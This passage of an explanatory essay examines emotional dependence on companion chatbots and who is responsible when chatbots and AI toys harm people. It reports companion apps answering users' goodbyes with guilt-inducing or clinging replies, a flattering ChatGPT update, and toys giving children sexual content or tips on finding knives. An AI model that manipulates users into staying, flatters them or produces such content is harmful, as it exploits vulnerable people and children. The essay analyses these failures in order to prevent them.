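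Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, try to prevent the pattern instead of detecting it. They divide a user's relationship with a chatbot into five stages, from using it as a tool (stage 0) to letting it displace other people (stage 4). The system can't observe the stage directly, so it estimates a probability for each one from the user's messages. It then considers plans, which are sequences of reply types such as "offer companionship" or "maintain boundaries", and calculates how safe each plan is:

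V(plan) = the lowest value, across several models of the user, of P(no harmful stage in the next L messages)

It may use a plan only if V is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the highest risk the designers will accept.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 5%. A plan of constant companionship has a 0.97 probability of keeping a resilient user safe but only 0.90 for a susceptible one, so V is 0.90, below the required 0.95, and the system rejects the plan. A plan that starts with a warm reply and later encourages the user to call a friend has probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96, so V is 0.96 and the plan passes. The chatbot can therefore be warm now as long as it can still continue safely, which a filter that checks one message at a time can't take into account.

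Picano and Niyato tested the planner on simulated users. When protective replies had only a weak effect, planning ahead reduced harm and kept the chatbot about as useful as a filter with memory did. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the planner estimates the probability that a given reply makes someone more dependent, and nobody yet knows the real probabilities. Measuring them would require long trials, which companies have not run.

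OpenAI has introduced short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one chat to the next for a limited time, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). In the company's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the rate of safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several chats. OpenAI gives no starting rate for that figure, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance, the risk that most obviously builds up from one chat to the next.

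### What company policies say about emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it that October to make explicit that ChatGPT should support and respect users' relationships with other people.

OpenAI introduced the next major revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that encouraged a lonely man to consult it before every decision would violate that value, even if he enjoyed it.

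In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against models that optimise for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but must leave the decision to the user. Applied to emotional dependence, this would let ChatGPT mention that a user has cancelled on her friends three times this month, but not refuse to talk to her until she sees them.

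Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. This test resembles Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. It is hard to apply in a chat because a user may not be reflecting much late at night.

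These documents are statements of intent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI concedes its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Character.AI forbids users to create characters that give medical advice, yet Hengesbach and Winters easily found a "Therapist" character with 7.3 million interactions.

### Could protection have come sooner?

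Defenders of iterative deployment can cite OpenAI's record since August 2025. The company found a weakness in real use, admitted it publicly, and within months reported large improvements. It based some of its tests of long conversations on real situations, which it could not have done before people used the product. Seeing how people talk to ChatGPT late at night probably also helped it write its guides to emotional reliance.

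The speed of the improvement also counts against OpenAI. Its automated score for handling emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97% in seven weeks. OpenAI had warned of "over-reliance and dependence" in August 2024, a year before that work, but didn't make emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models until October 2025. Better models and a year of data may have made the work easier. Even so, the score rose so quickly once OpenAI set a target that the lack of one was probably the main reason for the delay.

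Several of the other safeguards (parental controls, break prompts and crisis numbers) were familiar from games consoles, gambling sites and social media long before 2022, so chatbot companies did not have to discover them. A company might reasonably have left them out of a small research preview. It is harder to justify ChatGPT's lack of parental controls in 2024, when it had well over 100 million users and was open to 13-year-olds.

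The weakness in long conversations was also visible early. When Microsoft capped the length of Bing chats in February 2023, it said very long sessions could confuse the underlying OpenAI model. Bing had made bizarre declarations of love rather than giving bad answers to suicidal users, so OpenAI may not have made the connection at once. But it had two and a half years to do so before it admitted the weakness in August 2025. Hengesbach and Winters found the same kind of failure with one researcher, a free account and five conversations, so testing for it didn't require hundreds of millions of users.

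## Whether less humanlike design would keep the benefits

Most of the safeguards described so far don't change the chatbot's manner. A more direct way to limit attachment is to make the chatbot less humanlike, and the charge of recklessness is stronger if companies could have done this easily without losing what helps people. They can make several separate changes: stop a chatbot from claiming feelings, tone down its first-person warmth, give it a less expressive voice, limit its memory, drop its persona, make it flatter users less, or remove messages that discourage people from leaving. Researchers have tested most of these, though often several at once.

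### Turning warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model. People talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and tried to build a relationship.

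The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that corresponds to a trait inside the model. While a model processes text, it represents that text as long lists of numbers. If h is one of these lists and v is the vector for relationship-seeking, the researchers replaced h with

h′ = h + λv

where λ works like a volume dial. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally, at +1 it seeks a relationship most strongly, and at −1 it avoids one. Users find it harder to talk a model out of this setting than out of a written instruction.

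In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but those who used them felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health was within about a twentieth of a standard deviation of the other group's, and their social health did not differ significantly.

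Over a month, then, an average adult seems to lose little by using a less friendly chatbot, apart from some initial appeal. This supports the critics, but the sample represented the general population, so the result may not hold for people with nobody else to talk to.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew sadder about parting from the model while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency forming. About 23% fitted this pattern. Roughly one more person fitted it for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. The pattern falls short of emotional dependence because it doesn't include harm, and the sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

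Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. When the researchers rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model scored 0.28, about halfway between the unaltered model and the setting that produced the most attachment. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

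### What warmth adds

The best evidence that warmth helps comes from an experiment with 1,381 people in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale after 15 minutes with a caring companion, and by 2.1 points after the same time with a general assistant that offered no emotional responses. It did not change significantly with a program limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People also felt much more heard by the companion (71 points) than by the assistant (25 points).

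On these figures, the plain assistant provided only about a quarter of the relief that the companion did. But the two chatbots differed in much more than warmth. The assistant had no name, used formal and concise language, and displayed "Processing your request, please wait" while the companion displayed "writing". A company could remove Jessie's claims to care without making it as curt as the assistant.

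The two experiments are compatible, since warmth may give people short-term relief without improving their health by the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues also found that warmer versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points right after a conversation, and that this benefit shrank over the month.

Some users don't want the warmth. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one person called the "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another found the message kind despite knowing it was automated. People may also prefer one design but benefit more from another. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, gave 13 people three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. People often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more with the empathetic ones.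 The study was far too small to settle the matter.

### Voice, memory and flattery

A neutral voice is not obviously safer than an engaging one. In the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, people using the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. An early version of the paper by Fang and colleagues reported less loneliness and dependence with either voice than with text, after adjusting for time spent. Among heavy users, however, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that people who scored high for emotional dependence after the first week became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text.

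Adjusting for how long people talked hides any harm a pleasant voice does by making them talk for longer. The later version of the paper found no significant effect of voice or text on any of these outcomes, so the trial gives companies little reason to expect that a duller voice would protect anyone.

Limiting a chatbot's memory also seems to do little to reduce attachment. Kirk and colleagues let half of the models draw on earlier chats. People clearly noticed and saw the model as slightly more of a friend, but the memory had little effect on their attachment or health. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered previous sessions, another's had a summary of the person's answers to a questionnaire, and a third's started afresh each day. Closeness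 grew mainly through repeated contact, not through what the chatbot knew.

After a pilot in which the model escalated the emotional content of some conversations, Akbulut and colleagues instructed all three versions not to. A companion app without that instruction might use its memory differently. Five days or a month of use is also too short to build the years of shared history that users grieve for when a companion forgets them.

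The case for removing flattery is stronger. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults how 15 design features affected their use of chatbots. Validation was the only feature whose reported effect differed significantly between those who were dependent on AI and those who were not, and the dependent group said it somewhat increased their use. Self-reports are weak evidence of cause, but Akbulut and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that also support removing flattery. In one, flattering advice made people less willing to act considerately in a conflict, and in the other, longer exposure to it lowered their satisfaction with human company.

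### What teenagers prefer

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, to read two chatbot conversations of almost equal length. In both, a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot suggests talking to the group. In the "relational" version, the chatbot also says that it cares, is proud of the pupil and will always be there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it says that AI has no feelings and explains that many students have this experience.

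| Preferred style | Children | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 67% | 53% |
| Transparent | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally good | 19% | 18% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. The parents were more cautious than their children, but most still chose the relational style.

The children felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot, rating it 3.6 out of 5 against 2.8 for the transparent one, and trusted it more (3.95 to 3.64). They may well have found it somewhat more helpful too. The gap in helpfulness (4.29 to 3.88) was larger than the gap in trust, although of the two only the gap in trust was statistically significant. These ratings don't quite support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that children found the two chatbots similarly helpful, which would mean that transparency doesn't reduce the benefit.

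Children who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. This suggests that the children most drawn to a chatbot that claims to care may have the most reason to rely on it. But the differences were moderate. The first group had about average anxiety for their age, while the smaller group who preferred the transparent style had unusually little. The children were also judging a short script, so their preferences can't show whether either style would make a child dependent.

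### Messages that discourage leaving

Retention tactics are the easiest humanlike feature to condemn. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used a language model to pose as a user on six companion apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of them classified the replies.

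On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

These shares cover only conversations in which the user said goodbye, and people often leave without doing so. In three other collections of chats, between 12% and 23% included a goodbye. At those rates, about 4% to 9% of all conversations with the five apps would contain a manipulative reply to a goodbye. But goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so the heaviest users might get these replies most often.

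De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people saw a farewell exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
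|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that it is too soon to go | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but not because people were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger contributed to the extra messages people sent in reply to all five. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and one assured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

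Staying an extra minute or so is not emotional dependence, and anyone might answer a friend who has one more thing to say. These results matter more for someone already trying to cut down. They also suggest that market pressure won't remove the most effective tactic, because the hint didn't make people any keener to quit. Recognising the tactic seems to help, since Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) reports that people who perceive manipulative intent become less curious.

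The audit doesn't prove that companies planned these replies. Models learn from fiction, in which lovers plead and cling, and users write many of Character.AI's characters. But a company can find the problem by testing a few hundred goodbyes on its own product, and Flourish shows that a companion can work without such replies. The neutral farewell in the first experiment wished the user a calm and peaceful day. Switching to it would cut some minutes of use without taking away anything users had enjoyed.

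### Support without claims of feeling

A chatbot can reply to bad news with "I hate that this happened to you" or with "That sounds painful. What happened next?" Both are warm, but only the first claims a feeling. If the second comforts people just as well, companies can drop claims to have feelings while keeping nearly all of the benefit.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to testing whether less humanlike design would keep the benefits in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat for a few minutes with versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis, varied its speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The researchers barred every version from claiming to be human or to have emotions. People still wrote more messages to the most humanlike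 version than to the plainest, but they did not trust it more in a game where they decided how many points to entrust to the chatbot.

So a chatbot can be warm and engaging without claiming to feel anything. It is less certain that it can comfort someone as well as a chatbot that claims feelings, because these conversations were about everyday subjects such as food. None of these experiments tested this directly by comparing two equally warm chatbots, only one of which claims feelings, among lonely people.

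Dropping the claims may also do less to prevent attachment than critics hope. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 78% rated a chatbot under similar restrictions as empathetic and 75% as conscious. The question about consciousness may have suggested the idea, since fewer than 0.5% mentioned it when asked to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human.

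A chatbot's claim to have feelings can make users feel they should look after it, even if they don't believe the claim. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), a participant who wanted to comfort a sad-looking chatbot wrote, "I know it can't really feel emotions", and another thought it would be cruel not to comfort it. A user who feels responsible for a companion's happiness has one more reason not to leave it. Removing that reason seems worthwhile even if much of the attachment remains.

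### Losing users to warmer rivals

Companies can object that a cautious company would lose its users to a careless one, leaving those users worse off. OpenAI's managers evidently had a similar worry in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The worry has some basis, since 76% of people in the ten-country experiment said they wanted a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used.

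But those people had talked to it for only about four minutes. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions lost more than half of their lead over the colder ones within a month, partly because people found the colder ones increasingly engaging. Responses also differed between countries. Humanlike design made Brazilians keener to use the chatbot again, while a version with a humanlike name and style but no added warmth put Japanese users off. These national results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

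Even if some users leave, a plainer design can still reduce harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warm chatbot makes 2 in 1,000 users dependent, a plainer one 1 in 1,000 and a careless rival 5 in 1,000. If a share s of users moves to the rival, the number of dependent users per 1,000 is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × 5 = 1 + 4s

This is below 2 as long as fewer than a quarter of users switch. Some who leave might go back to their friends, or not replace the chatbot at all. The competition argument therefore depends on how many people leave and where they go, which none of these experiments measured. It is a reasonable defence of moderate warmth but a poor defence of manipulative goodbyes, which users don't enjoy. It also supports holding every company to the same standard more than it supports letting each one match its least careful rival.

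### Control over memory and help with leaving

Some proposals would keep the warmth and give users more control over the relationship. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as relevant to teenagers, though it could not verify the writers' ages. Many posts described comfort or a chance to rehearse difficult conversations. Others described guilt and grief, even though the writers knew the companion was artificial. The researchers recommend letting users control what a companion remembers and take their data elsewhere, and giving them technical and emotional support when they leave.

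A user with control over memory could delete what she had said about an ex-boyfriend without losing the rest of the companion's history. Since memory had little effect on attachment in the trials, the main benefits are probably privacy and a sense of control. Exporting data helps someone whose companion is about to disappear, but it can also make quitting harder, because a user who is trying to stop can rebuild the same companion in another app.

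A person who wants to stop using a chatbot needs something different, such as a pause button, an end to notifications and a way to close their account without being urged to stay. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes humanlike appeals that pressure attached users to keep their accounts.

A less humanlike design might also make endings easier. *"Death" of a Chatbot* examined posts in which people who treated the chatbot as a person wrote of grief and heartbreak when it ended, while those who only mildly treated it as a person complained about poor service. The two groups may have wanted different things from the start, so this doesn't prove that a plainer chatbot would have spared anyone grief. Companies could test this by offering different kinds of help to users who ask to leave, then checking some months later who had stopped and how they were.

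## How responsibility divides among providers, deployers, designers and users

When a companion chatbot pleads with a user not to leave, several parties may have contributed. One company trained the model on text in which many lovers beg their partners to stay. Another built the app and decided what to optimise. Someone else may have written the character and described it as possessive, and the user chose that character over a cheerful one. They can blame one another, since each could have made the plea less likely.

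### From model maker to user

The model maker trains the language model and often sells access to it. An app company builds a product on the model by adding hidden instructions, a memory, a voice and filters. On services such as Character.AI, a persona author, usually another user, writes the character. The user supplies the other half of the conversation. Most talking toys similarly send the child's words over the internet to an AI company and read the answer aloud.

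Other parties influence the product from outside this chain. App stores and online shops decide what to sell and which age rating to show. Investors supply money and may press for growth. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in Character.AI in 2023, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion the next year to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Parents buy the toy or phone and can set limits on it if the product allows them.

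### Provider, deployer, developer, operator

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the official definitions in the EU's AI Act. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but not for personal, non-professional purposes. A clinic that gives patients a chatbot to talk to between appointments is a deployer, while a patient who opens ChatGPT at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

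One product can have two providers. If a toymaker puts OpenAI's model into a talking bear, OpenAI is the provider of the model and the toymaker is the provider of the bear. The toymaker doesn't become a provider of the model by adjusting it slightly. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that this requires substantial retraining, with a rough threshold of a third of the computing used to train the original model.

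One firm can also fill several roles. OpenAI is the provider of both the GPT models and ChatGPT, and it is a deployer when its staff use ChatGPT to answer customers. The Act has no separate role for designers, so an employed designer's choices count as the company's.

American usage is looser. "Developer" often means the company that trained the model, but OpenAI uses the word for its business customers. "Operator" is more ambiguous still, so "the operator is responsible" can refer to quite different companies. In California's law on companion chatbots, the word means whoever offers such a chatbot to users in the state. Anthropic uses it for companies that build products on Claude, and in the EU Act it covers six roles, including importers and distributors.

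These titles determine who has which legal duties, but not who is to blame. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys argue in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (2027) that current American and European laws don't make clear enough who is responsible for harm from companion chatbots.

### Four tests of responsibility

People usually assign responsibility by asking who could foresee the harm, who controlled the feature that caused it, who profited, and who could have prevented it most easily.

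A company can be expected to foresee what it could have found out by looking, as well as some uses that it forbids. The EU AI Act's term for such use is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a company that bans users under 13 can still foresee that some 12-year-olds will use its chatbot.

Developers may not fully control how human a chatbot's language seems, as Teo and colleagues point out, but they have much more control over notifications, memory, age limits and the instructions that define a persona.

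The argument from profit is that whoever gains from a risky activity should also bear its losses. This is a good reason to make a company pay for harm, but profit is a poor test of blame, because a charity that gave away a dangerous chatbot could be just as reckless.

The idea behind the last test comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. As an invented example, suppose 100 toymakers use the same model. Making it suitable for children would cost the model maker $2 million once, or the toymakers $200,000 each, $20 million in total. If 500,000 parents each supervised two hours of play instead, they would spend a million hours, so the model maker should do the work. But that doesn't prove the model maker is the most to blame if something goes wrong, since the toymaker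 may have known more about the children.

The tests give different answers for different products:

| Test | A firm's own assistant | A toy on another firm's model | A platform with user-written characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could foresee the harm | The firm | The toymaker, and the model maker in general terms | The platform, and an author who intends harm |
| Controlled the feature | The firm, apart from users' settings | The toymaker for the persona, the model maker for the model and access to it | The author for the description, the platform for nearly everything else |
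| Profited | The firm | Both firms | Mainly the platform |
| Could prevent it most cheaply | The firm | The model maker for faults in the model, the toymaker for faults in the toy | The platform |

### A firm that runs its own assistant

Under all four tests, responsibility for ChatGPT falls mainly on OpenAI. It trains the model, writes the hidden instructions, runs the filters, collects the subscription fees and can see how people use the product. It also chose the reward signals for the flattering update of April 2025 and tested that update itself, so it can't blame a supplier.

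Users have some control. In November 2025 OpenAI let them choose among eight preset personalities and adjust how warm ChatGPT sounded and how often it used emojis. Users who turn up the warmth have made a choice, but OpenAI decided how far the setting would go, and only OpenAI could find out what happened to the many people who turned it up.

### The talking bear

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sells a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that runs on other companies' language models. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and three other AI toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund's report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers had not mentioned. Two of the four sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving, as some companion apps do.

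Kumma, the toy that had the sexual conversations, let its owner choose among several models, so its failures can't all be attributed to OpenAI. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reports that the sexual answers came from tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default. The tips on where to find knives, pills and matches came from tests with a model from the French company Mistral.

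OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. It told FOX Business that its rules against endangering minors "apply to every developer using our API" (the connection through which a customer's software sends text to the model) and that it monitors and enforces them. Yet OpenAI acted only after a consumer group published its findings. Either OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the conversations or nobody acted on what it detected.

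FoloToy stopped selling its toys, then resumed sales after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Reports then conflicted about which model Kumma was using. AFP found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, while Gizmodo found the words "powered by GPT-4o". Landymore found GPT-5.1 among the options for owners and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. But Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that FoloToy was still cut off.

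Parents therefore could not reliably find out which company's model their child's toy used. If the toy gives a dangerous answer, they may not know which AI company to warn, and that company may never learn of the problem.

FoloToy bears the most responsibility for the original failure. It sold the Kumma bear for children, picked the default model, and could have discovered the problem by talking to the bear for an hour. Later evidence suggests it could also have fixed the problem. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when PIRG tested seven AI toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Alilo's plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Alilo had told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and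 detailed" review, so by 2026 it could not claim to be unaware of the problem.

### Passing the duty down

OpenAI has said that toymakers using its models are responsible for keeping minors safe and away from age-inappropriate content. Model makers commonly set such conditions in usage policies, which customers accept to get access.

This arrangement can be sensible when the risk comes from how the toymaker uses the model. A model that answers adult questions isn't defective just because it is unsuitable for toddlers, and the toymaker knows that its customers are toddlers. But the tendency of safeguards to weaken in long conversations is closer to a hidden defect, which the toymaker may have no way of discovering. A contract can oblige the toymaker to prevent this weakening, but it doesn't give the toymaker the model maker's data or the power to retrain the model.

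The companies also did little to check who was accepting these duties. For a report in March 2026, PIRG signed up for developer access as if it were a new customer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built an imitation AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

Anthropic's was one of those three, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News story, so its question about minors didn't prevent anyone from building the bear. Anthropic has extra rules for products used by under-18s, but NBC News found that developers who signed up as individuals rather than organisations never saw them. Google bans products aimed at under-18s, yet PIRG found five toys that claimed to use its Gemini models.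 Some toymakers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, which made their claims look unreliable.

Safety checks by both companies would protect children better than checks by one. If the model maker's filter misses 10% of harmful replies and the toymaker's filter also misses 10%, 1% get past both, provided the filters fail independently. But if both tend to fail late in long conversations, the share could be close to 10%. The companies would have to test the finished toy to find out.

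The National (2025) reported that Mattel, which had announced a partnership with OpenAI that year, put its plans on hold after child safety groups objected. A large toymaker could evidently wait, while a small one that depends on Christmas sales would find waiting harder, but that pressure doesn't make its toy any safer.

Retailers pass duties to sellers in a similar way. In November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, and many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds while giving its age range as 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires third-party sellers to obey the law. It can't be expected to test every toy itself, but it could easily search its own listings for contradictory ages.

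### Characters written by users

On Character.AI, the person who wrote a harmful character may be a 16-year-old who never expected anyone else to use it. She controls the name, the description and perhaps a few sample lines. The company controls the model, the filters, the search results, the notifications and the age limits. It also knows how many people use each character and takes most of the revenue.

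Responsibility shifts towards the platform as a character becomes popular. The company might reasonably miss one bad character among millions, but it has no such excuse for the popular "Therapist" that breaks the company's own rules, because anyone can find it with a one-word search.

An author who deliberately writes a character to encourage self-starvation is responsible for that, whatever the platform does. An author who makes a living from a persona is also responsible for it. Under the EU AI Act, a hobbyist who writes characters for fun is probably neither a provider, because she hasn't developed an AI system, nor a deployer, because her use is personal. An influencer who sells access to a chatbot version of herself acts professionally, so she may well be a provider or a deployer.

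### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He wanted to ask what each person did, what they knew and what they could have done instead, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

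OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but someone also decided to release it despite the testers' doubts. Many people contributed to the mistake, which makes it harder for outsiders to identify those responsible but doesn't show that nobody was responsible.

Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is fully to blame. Damages are different, because a court can divide them between defendants. OpenAI may be right that FoloToy was responsible for Kumma's conversations, but this doesn't show that OpenAI wasn't responsible too.

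The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 paper that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict or control. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible in such cases.

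Nobody at OpenAI or FoloToy chose Kumma's words, but a company can be responsible for words it didn't exactly predict. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though he couldn't predict whom it would bite, or when. FoloToy could predict that a model made for adults would sometimes talk like an adult, and the improvement in Kumma's behaviour shows that someone could control it well enough.

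The gap is more plausible for slow harm to an adult who seemed fine at the start. Teo and colleagues call this an "emergent vulnerability", because it develops through the conversations and nobody can fully specify it in advance. In 2022, a company might honestly not have known that a cheerful engineer with many friends could come to depend on its chatbot. That excuse weakens as the company collects evidence from its users, and a company that avoids looking for the evidence can't use the excuse.

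A more lasting gap may arise with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After release, the model maker can't see the conversations or cut off a careless customer, so it has more reason to test the model beforehand.

### What users and parents owe

Critics have good reasons to move responsibility from users to companies. A company can study millions of conversations, while a user sees only their own. Users also can't inspect the chatbot's hidden instructions, and if they become dependent, the product has weakened the judgement they need to protect themselves. Knox and colleagues list several causes of harmful traits in AI companions that are outside the user's control, including commercial incentives, short product-design cycles, and designs that satisfy people's immediate desires at the expense of what they want for themselves. They compare such designs to giving a cigarette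 to someone who is trying to quit.

Some users take on responsibility that should belong to the company. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but still felt "negligent in creating something" whose existence relied on their conversations, and worried about what would happen to it afterwards. A designer could have relieved this guilt by giving the story a kind ending. Some Tamagotchis, for example, grew up, found a partner and left without dying.

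Still, adult users bear some responsibility, because they can stop, tell a friend, or choose not to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and concluded that users and chatbots produce emotional support together, and that online communities then endorse or challenge it. If so, users help to shape their chatbots, and a forum that assures someone their chatbot is conscious also bears some responsibility.

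Blame for past harm is separate from responsibility for taking care in future. A woman who notices that she has stopped seeing her friends has good reason to cut down on chatbot use, whoever caused the problem, and only she can do it. But she may not be to blame for becoming dependent. OpenAI has argued in court that a teenager's death followed from his misuse of ChatGPT. Even if such a user broke the terms of service, the company still has to explain what it did about users it could expect to break them.

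Parents' responsibility depends on what they know and what they can do. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children under five and recommends "extreme caution" from six to 13, according to *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026). A parent who has read this advice and leaves a talking bear in a toddler's cot every night has taken a risk. In a Common Sense Media poll, nearly one parent in five wanted AI toys to act as friends or give emotional comfort, so some of the demand comes from parents.

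But 79% of the parents in the poll were concerned about difficulty limiting their child's use of such toys. Parents can't be expected to know that a toy's filters weaken as a conversation goes on, and they can't use a control the company hasn't built. Meta, for example, was in a poor position to say that parents should have used more control until it introduced the off switch its own staff had asked for.

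### Individual engineers

When a company is responsible for harm, its employees can also be responsible. Thompson's approach implies that an employee's share depends on what they knew and how much power they had. The engineer who added thumbs-up data to the reward for ChatGPT may have had no reason to expect harm. An executive who read the testers' doubts and could have delayed the release had more reason to expect harm and more power to prevent it.

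An employee who knows about a danger should at least report it, as Gretchen Krueger did at OpenAI and child safety staff did at Meta. When superiors overrule such a warning, most of the responsibility moves to them. The employee may still have to refuse to build the feature if the likely harm is serious enough, though refusing is much harder for someone whose visa depends on the job than for a founder with millions of dollars in shares.

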